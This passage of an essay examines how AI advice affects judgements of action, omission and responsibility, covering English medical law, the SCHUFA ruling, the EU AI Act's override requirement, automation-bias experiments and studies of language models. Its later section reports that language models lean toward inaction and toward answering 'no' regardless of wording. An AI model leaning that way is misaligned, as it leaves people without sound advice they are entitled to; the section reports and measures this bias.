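Even when the person had been selfish *against* the advice, participants gave the adviser an average of about 16 points out of 100. It's hard to see how someone who recommended generosity is responsible for a selfish choice, so some participants were probably using the scale loosely. The difference between following and rejecting, about 20 points, is a better measure. Participants also had to treat responsibility as a fixed amount when using the scale, and Leib and colleagues suggest that people might not think of it that way when deciding on a punishment.

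Participants punished people more for making a choice against advice than for making the same choice on advice, and the increase was much larger for selfish choices. They spent an extra 1.78 points on punishing selfish people who had rejected advice, and an extra 0.50 on generous people who had. In the chemotherapy experiments, US adults judged the doctor more harshly for going against the AI, by the same amount whichever dose she gave. One likely reason for the difference is that rejecting advice to be generous makes selfishness look deliberate, while neither dose suggests a bad motive.

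Compared with having no advice, following selfish advice reduced the selfish person's punishment by 1.07 points, while rejecting generous advice increased it by only 0.71 points. The radiologist, by contrast, gained little from agreeing with the AI and lost a lot by contradicting it. A recommendation may be a better excuse for a choice that people would condemn anyway than for an honest mistake.

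Courts don't always excuse people for following algorithmic advice. Leib and colleagues mention lawyers fined between $1,000 and $15,000 for relying on AI-generated advice, including one who submitted documents with false information. In such cases, lawyers are accountable for the documents they file, regardless of who or what supplied the contents.

### Stopping life support

In the English case *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, called stopping life-sustaining treatment an omission, even though it can involve a physical act. Anthony Bland was in a persistent vegetative state, and the hospital trust had asked for a declaration that it could lawfully stop the treatment keeping him alive.

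According to The Independent's *Law report*, the judges ruled that a doctor may not bring about a patient's death by a positive act, but that discontinuing life support is an omission. Stopping life support is lawful when the treatment is futile, because the patient is unconscious and has no prospect of improving, and when responsible medical opinion supports the decision.

Lord Goff, one of the judges, admitted that it could be hard to call the doctor's conduct an omission, since ending life support may require a positive step. But he saw no relevant difference between stopping life support and never starting it. Either way, the doctor allows the patient to die from an existing condition.

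So it isn't absurd to call something an omission just because the doctor has to use her hands. A doctor who follows a program's advice might hope that the same reasoning applies to her. It does if the program recommends withdrawing life support, though it would apply equally if she had no program. It doesn't if the program recommends the procedure for the infected patient. The procedure is a new treatment, and any brain damage it causes is not damage from the condition he already had. (McMahan reaches a similar result about doctors who withdraw their own aid.)

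In the ruling, responsible medical opinion affects only whether the omission is lawful. The judges didn't say that other doctors' approval makes stopping treatment an omission. If a program's recommendation matters under this approach, it would most naturally be part of the evidence that a decision was medically sound.

According to *Procedures on Withdrawal of Life Support Treatment*, Lord Browne-Wilkinson thought the case depended on how far the doctors had a right to keep invading Bland's body without his consent. If they had no right to continue feeding him artificially, they couldn't breach a duty by stopping. On this view, the treatment needs a justification every day it continues, even though continuing it is the status quo. The baseline is an untreated patient, and neither habit nor a recommendation would change it.

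### One test for acts and omissions

The classification mattered in *Bland* because a positive act to end a patient's life is unlawful, while an omission is unlawful only if it breaches a duty. It matters much less in most medical cases, because doctors owe their patients a duty of care and so can be liable for omissions as well as acts.

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that under English law a doctor who fails to use an AI tool that would have prevented a misdiagnosis may in principle be liable. Berz treats this as a question about the quality of the doctor's conduct within "a continuous process of care", rather than one for the special rules on omissions.

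The main English test for medical negligence comes from *Bolam*, a 1957 case about a patient who was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy. The hospital hadn't given him relaxant drugs or held him down. The hospital was not negligent, because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted this practice. In *Bolitho* (1997), a child died after not being given a breathing tube. The House of Lords added that the medical opinion must have a logical basis, and found that in this case it did.

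Both cases concerned something the medical staff had not done, and the courts could apply the test without first deciding whether it was an act or an omission. Inaction doesn't always protect a doctor from liability. In *Marriott* (1999), the court found a doctor's failure to refer a patient for further investigation indefensible, even though the risk of serious harm was small.

So the doctor with the infected patient has little reason to care whether a court would call her choice an action or an omission. She can't excuse brain damage from the untreated infection by saying that she did nothing, or brain damage from the procedure by saying that she only followed the program. In either case, the court will ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have accepted her decision and whether their view was logical. Treating would probably be easier to defend because it carries the lower risk.

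### When a doctor has to explain herself

English courts use clinical guidelines as something like a baseline. A doctor who follows guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments for the health service in England, normally has strong evidence that she acted reasonably. If she departs from established protocols, whether by giving a drug or withholding one, she needs to explain why, or the court may infer that she was negligent.

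AI recommendations don't automatically have this status. Berz concludes that doctors currently have no general duty to follow them, even if the system is more accurate than the average doctor. Such a system may not be more accurate than the particular doctor using it, and it may do badly with patients unlike those in its training data.

Berz thinks a doctor could have a duty to follow a system's recommendation only if three conditions are met. Using the system must be lawful and suitable for the patient, a body such as NICE must have endorsed the system, and the doctor must be able to understand in clinical terms why it produced the recommendation. Even then, rejecting the recommendation wouldn't be negligent in itself, but the doctor would need a clinical reason, such as a feature of the patient that the system wasn't designed for.

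On this account, an AI recommendation gains legal force by becoming part of accepted practice. The two baselines in the chemotherapy experiments would then merge, because rejecting an endorsed system's advice would itself depart from standard care. Until then, a court following Berz's approach would give more weight to standard care than to a conflicting AI recommendation. US adults in 2020, by contrast, thought it more reasonable to accept nonstandard advice than to reject it.

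Following a recommendation can also be negligent. In Berz's view, doctors who rely on an endorsed system are at first sight acting reasonably, but they may lose this protection if they use the system outside its intended purpose or ignore signs that its output is wrong. Doctors who accept an unexplained recommendation when a patient's life is at stake may have a duty to investigate further. But if ordinary tests confirm the recommendation, they can rely on it even if nobody can explain how the system arrived at it.

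Record-keeping matters because courts can draw conclusions from missing evidence against the party who should have kept it. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer hadn't carried out compulsory noise assessments, so the court looked more favourably on the claimant's evidence. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, the court drew no such conclusion from a missing call log, which there was no duty to keep. Berz argues that doctors should record both an AI's advice and how they weighed it.

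A record of this kind protects a doctor whether she follows or overrides the advice, as long as her reasons are good. It may work much as the radiologist's second look at the scan does, by showing that she thought about the advice. A doctor who clicked "approve" without reading the recommendation would have no reasons to record.

### When a score counts as the decision

In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case (C-634/21) involving SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. An applicant who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had assessed her creditworthiness. The court had to consider a claim that the lender, rather than SCHUFA, had made the decision.

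EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there could be a gap in the applicant's protection, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the lender might be unable to explain the score.

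In the terms used here, a credit score is a prediction rather than a recommendation, because it contains no advice to refuse the loan. The Court looked at how lenders use the score in practice, so a prediction can count as a decision if lenders nearly always act on it.

The ruling that a company's automated score is a decision leaves room for a second decision by the person who relies on it. The Court was considering whether the applicant had certain legal protections against SCHUFA. It didn't hold that the lender had done nothing, and the lender still refused the loan. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that the bank employee who sent the refusal only let the score take effect.

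The test also depends on how much that person relies on the output. A doctor who weighs a program's advice against her own knowledge of both risks has a much stronger claim to have made the decision herself than a lender who rejects nearly everyone with a low score. The more closely people follow a system, the easier it is to say that its operator made the decision.

### A legal power to override

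The EU's AI Act addresses the same problem through design. *Article 14* requires providers to supply a high-risk AI system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly and stop it safely. In any particular situation, they must also be able to decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

Letting a system's output stand can be an omission only if the person could have stopped the system. Article 14 requires that overseers have a real power to override it, which makes it harder for an overseer to say that she had no control over the result.

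Article 14 also mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Providers must enable overseers to remain aware of it, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

A hospital's working conditions are part of that context. An overseer who has ten seconds for each case, or who must justify every disagreement to a manager, has the power to override but little opportunity to use it. How she expects jurors to react may also discourage her from overriding. Article 14 requires that she be able to reject the output, but it doesn't protect her from people who think a reasonable doctor would have accepted it.

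These rules do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed many of the obligations for high-risk systems. According to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include credit assessment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products. Berz places medical devices that need an independent safety assessment in this second group, so in European hospitals the rules may not cover a program like the one in the running example until then.

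## Recommendations to do nothing, and systems that stay silent

People can override a system most easily when it displays an output. Many medical programs display nothing for most patients, and the advice they do give may be to do nothing.

If a program advises against treating the infected patient, withholding treatment is "doing nothing" in both senses, as in the right-hand column of the original four-case table. It is an omission by any test, so a doctor who withholds the procedure doesn't need to reclassify her choice to feel that she did nothing. The advice matters more to a doctor who wants to treat, because she would now both intervene and go against the program.

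The invented values used earlier to compare the three hypotheses illustrate how much this could change the risk she accepts. Without advice, she accepts a procedure risk of up to about 13%. Under addition, damage from the procedure counts as 2 instead of 1.5, and her limit falls to 10%. Under shared cause, damage from the infection counts as 0.7 instead of 1, and her limit falls to about 9%. Under replacement, her limit stays at about 13% because inaction was already her baseline. Omission bias and wrong advice to refrain both favor inaction here, whereas advice to treat would have worked against the bias.

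### When people reject an all-clear

Advice to do nothing can be hard to follow. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor. For half of them, the computer recommended an emergency shutdown while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed overheating, but the computer found nothing wrong even when the supervisor asked it to check again. Skitka told the students how reliable the computer and the gauges were, and varied the figures so that neither was more reliable overall.

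On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to 1 (always following the computer), students averaged 0.36 when the computer recommended shutting down the reactor and −0.38 when it gave an all-clear. They followed the computer about 68% of the time in the first group and about 31% in the second. Both groups therefore shut down the reactor in nearly 70% of their choices, whether the computer or the gauges indicated a shutdown.

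Skitka calls this an action bias, the opposite of omission bias, but some of it may have been ordinary caution. A needless shutdown cuts off electricity for hours, while leaving an overheating reactor on could release radioactivity, so it makes sense to shut the reactor down on weaker evidence. The preference for shutting down was smaller when there was no danger to health, though it didn't disappear. In a similar experiment about a car that might be overheating, students preferred to stop the car in a safe neighbourhood but not in an unsafe one.

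### Is silence a recommendation?

A recommendation is a statement of what to do, so a program that displays nothing hasn't made one. But silence can give a doctor the same information as a recommendation not to treat if she knows the program checks every patient and displays an alert whenever it would advise treatment. If she doesn't know this, the blank screen could also mean that the program lacked data or isn't meant for this illness.

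*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a system whose silence clearly isn't advice. Workers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to investigate calls about possible abuse or neglect. A program scores each family's risk from 1 to 20, but it displays the score only if it has enough information, which it did for 92.5% of calls. A worker who took a missing score as a sign of low risk would be mistaken.

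Software for reading mammograms is a less clear case. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, studied a program that marks possibly cancerous areas. Its designers meant the marks only to draw attention to areas the reader might have overlooked, and didn't intend the lack of a mark to count against calling a woman back for tests.

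People who read mammograms may treat a program's silence as a recommendation, even though its designers never intended it as one. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a reader who would normally call a woman back because of a moderately suspicious feature might wait to see whether the program marks it, and not call her back if it doesn't.

It also matters why someone does nothing after the program stays silent. Alberdi and colleagues use Joachim Meyer's distinction between *compliance*, which is acting on a warning, and *reliance*, which is not acting because the system indicates that all is well. A doctor who would have left the patient alone anyway isn't relying on the program in this sense. In the running example, silence should make even less difference, because she already knows both risks and the program has no further information.

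### Omission errors that aren't omissions

Research on automation bias uses "omission" and "commission" differently from research on omission bias. In automation bias research, an *omission error* means failing to notice a problem because the system didn't flag it, and a *commission error* means following a wrong directive despite better evidence.

The best-known experiment is in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They gave 80 students a simulated flight task in which they had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching several gauges and a map. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges never did.

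The aid did not announce six of the 100 events. According to Skitka, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students with only the instruments. The aid also gave six wrong directives, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them (65%). The aid still helped overall, since students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

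Aviation Today (2000) reports that nearly all the pilots in a simulated flight shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they later said the warning alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

People don't always follow a faulty system so readily. A technical fault in Allegheny County caused the program to display some wrong risk scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. These workers could consult the caller's account and the family's records, and they had more time than a student who must watch gauges while steering.

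The two vocabularies classify the doctor's choices like this:

| What happens | Action or omission? | Term in automation research |
|---|---|---|
| **The program wrongly recommends the procedure, and she performs it** | Action | Commission error |
| **The program wrongly advises against the procedure, and she withholds it** | Omission | Depends on the definition |
| **The program displays nothing, and she never notices the infection** | Neither, because an omission has to be knowing | Omission error |
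| **The program displays nothing, and she knowingly leaves the infection untreated** | Omission | Omission error, if she did so because there was no alert |

The definitions differ on how to classify following wrong advice to do nothing. Skitka defines a commission error as following a wrong directive, which would include a directive to do nothing. De-Arteaga and colleagues define it as *taking action* on a wrong recommendation, so a doctor who wrongly withheld treatment would make an omission error. This problem didn't arise in the flight experiment because the aid only ever directed people to press something.

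This vocabulary counts against reclassification. When a student pressed a button on the aid's instruction, the researchers called it a commission, not an omission. But they were classifying mistakes and didn't study how it felt to make them, so their wording is only weak evidence about the students' experience.

Their questionnaire is more informative about this. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" tended to miss more events that the aid did not announce (a correlation of 0.44) and to follow more of its wrong directives (0.66). So people who acted on the aid's instructions could also feel that the aid was partly responsible. This fits shared cause at least as well as replacement. But the students answered after the task, and those who had relied on the aid most may have been looking for an excuse.

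### Reassurance from a missing alert

In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) propose the term *AI omission trust* for the tendency to treat a missing alert or a low-risk result as evidence that a patient is safe, regardless of how often the system misses things. Their example is an AI that detects 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. When it flags a nodule, the hospital makes the radiologist record her own assessment before she sees the AI's finding. When it reports no findings, nothing prompts her to do this. She looks less carefully and misses a nodule that the AI has also missed.

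This is a thought experiment, and Karraz and Shahin present the idea as a proposal for others to test, "not as an established empirical finding". They distinguish it from omission bias because it concerns what a doctor believes. A radiologist reassured by a system's silence thinks the patient is healthy, whereas a doctor with omission bias may know the patient is in danger and still prefer not to intervene.

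A radiologist can reasonably feel somewhat reassured when the AI flags nothing. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a nodule, and that the AI misses five of them and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy patients. It will stay silent for 815 patients, of whom five have a nodule, so the chance of a nodule in a patient it doesn't flag is about 0.6%, down from 10%. The radiologist makes a mistake if she treats 0.6% as zero and stops searching, because she will then miss all five.

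Karraz and Shahin argue that measures against automation bias won't help when a system stays silent, because the doctor then has no decision to pause over. Another of Skitka's experiments, with 144 students, provides a little evidence for this. Teaching students about both kinds of error lowered the number of wrong directives they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on how many unannounced events they missed. Working in pairs didn't reduce either kind of error.

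But the hospital in the thought experiment could require the radiologist to assess every scan before learning whether the AI flagged anything. This wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a radiologist who knows that the AI's result is coming might still hesitate to flag a borderline case, as Alberdi and colleagues suggest.

Two of Karraz and Shahin's other claims seem too strong. They think this kind of harm leaves no trace of the AI in the records, but a hospital could log a "no findings" result as easily as an alert. They also restrict automation bias to cases where the AI makes an active recommendation, although in 1999 Skitka and colleagues had included problems that people miss when a system stays silent. Their explanation, that doctors take silence as positive evidence instead of just paying less attention, may be new. Alberdi and colleagues describe another possibility, that false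 alarms take up so much of a reader's time that she doesn't finish searching and misses cancers even though she doesn't trust the program.

### Advisers that lean towards inaction

A program could also recommend inaction because of a bias of its own. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people's answers to moral dilemmas with those of language models. In a study with 285 people and 22 dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did. A second study, with 490 people, found the same, and most of the models, though not GPT-4o, also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded.

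404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates this with someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. If asked whether to leave the call and help, a model that prefers inaction and a model that prefers "no" should both answer "no". If asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping, the model that only prefers inaction should answer "yes", while the one that prefers "no" answers "no" again and contradicts itself. Cheung and colleagues found evidence that both biases come from fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

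The second bias, toward answering "no", could make the advice a doctor gets depend on how she words her question. If she asks such a model whether to perform the procedure, it advises her not to. If she asks whether to leave the infection alone, it also answers "no", which amounts to advice to treat. If its advice becomes her baseline, her wording has set that baseline.

Lee and colleagues built a larger test, the OMIT benchmark. It has 218 scenarios, each in two versions, like the story of the injured deer, in which the friend either waits for an instruction or goes ahead unless someone stops him. The model must answer yes or no to each version separately:

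| Tell the friend to go ahead? | Stop the friend? | What happens to the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes** | **No** | Dies quickly both times | Consistent |
| **No** | **Yes** | Goes on suffering both times | Consistent |
| **No** | **No** | Suffers in the first version, dies quickly in the second | Omission bias |
| **Yes** | **Yes** | Dies quickly in the first version, suffers in the second | Action bias |

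The benchmark looks for omission bias by finding models that decline to intervene both times, even though this leads to opposite outcomes. Counting how often a model leaves the deer alive wouldn't reveal the bias, because a model might object to killing it on principle. Lee and colleagues also made sure the person about to act was never the decision-maker's boss, since a model might let a boss's plan go ahead out of obedience. Experiments on people who follow advice need a similar precaution.

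The eight models in the main test showed omission bias in 6% to 55% of scenarios, with an average of 30%. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the rate was 49% for a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 11% for a large one. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of omission bias but the highest rate of action bias (23%), so it wasn't the most consistent. Five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, had omission bias rates of 6% to 25%.

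These figures are higher than they would be for moral dilemmas in general, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. In a random sample from the full set of scenarios, the eight models averaged about 17%.

Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by changing the instructions. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the average rate of omission bias fell from 30% to 14%, but action bias rose from 6% to 14%. Asking for a first answer and then the best case against it raised omission bias to 40%. The researchers think that a model that commits to an answer too early then generates justifications for its inaction.

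An important weakness of the benchmark is that inaction always means answering "no", so a model biased toward answering "no" gets the same score as one biased toward inaction. Cheung and colleagues had already found that many models are biased toward answering "no". Adding questions such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where "yes" means inaction, would help separate the two biases.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, also found that models' moral answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". It's therefore safer to conclude that many models sometimes lean towards inaction than to rely on any exact rate.

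A bias towards inaction might not always be a fault. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* suggests judging a bias by how well it works in practice. A chatbot that knows little about a patient may do less harm by advising against surgery than by recommending it. But this reason for caution about surgery wouldn't justify letting a scheduled operation go ahead while refusing to schedule the same operation.

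### When doing nothing is the departure

People don't always expect inaction. In *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002) asked 165 students which of two football coaches would feel more regret. Steenland fields three new players for the next match, Straathof keeps his team the same, and both teams lose 3–0.

When the story didn't mention any earlier match, 41 of 55 students chose Steenland, who had acted. When both teams had won their previous match, 50 of 55 chose him. But when both had lost that match 4–0, 37 of 55 chose Straathof, who had done nothing. Zeelenberg and colleagues call this the *inaction effect*.

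Ratings of responsibility followed a similar pattern in a second experiment with 75 students. After an earlier defeat, they rated the passive coach's responsibility for a new defeat at 5.2 out of 7 and the active coach's at 3.2. After an earlier win, they rated the passive coach at 2.9 and the active coach at 4.6. So inaction can make someone seem more or less responsible than action would, depending on the earlier result.

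In a third experiment, 38 of 50 students expected the passive coach to feel more regret when the earlier defeat was against another amateur team. When it was against professionals, only 27 of 50 did, about what chance would produce. Losing to professionals is little evidence that an amateur team needs changing, so the earlier loss seems to have mattered because it was evidence that something was wrong. This counts somewhat against the idea that a recommendation with no new information could change a doctor's baseline. However, the coaches had no adviser, and advice might create an expectation in another way.

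The inaction effect could also take away the comfort of following advice to do nothing. Suppose a doctor followed a program's advice to leave a patient untreated, and he got worse. The program now recommends waiting longer. If she waits, she neither treats the patient nor departs from the advice, so her choice counts as an omission by every test. But if he is harmed, she may feel like Straathof, who saw that his team was losing and changed nothing.

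An institution's rules can make doing nothing a departure from the default that takes an extra step. At the Allegheny County hotline, a program scores each child in a family for the risk of removal from home. If any child scores 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave the call uninvestigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed this approval.
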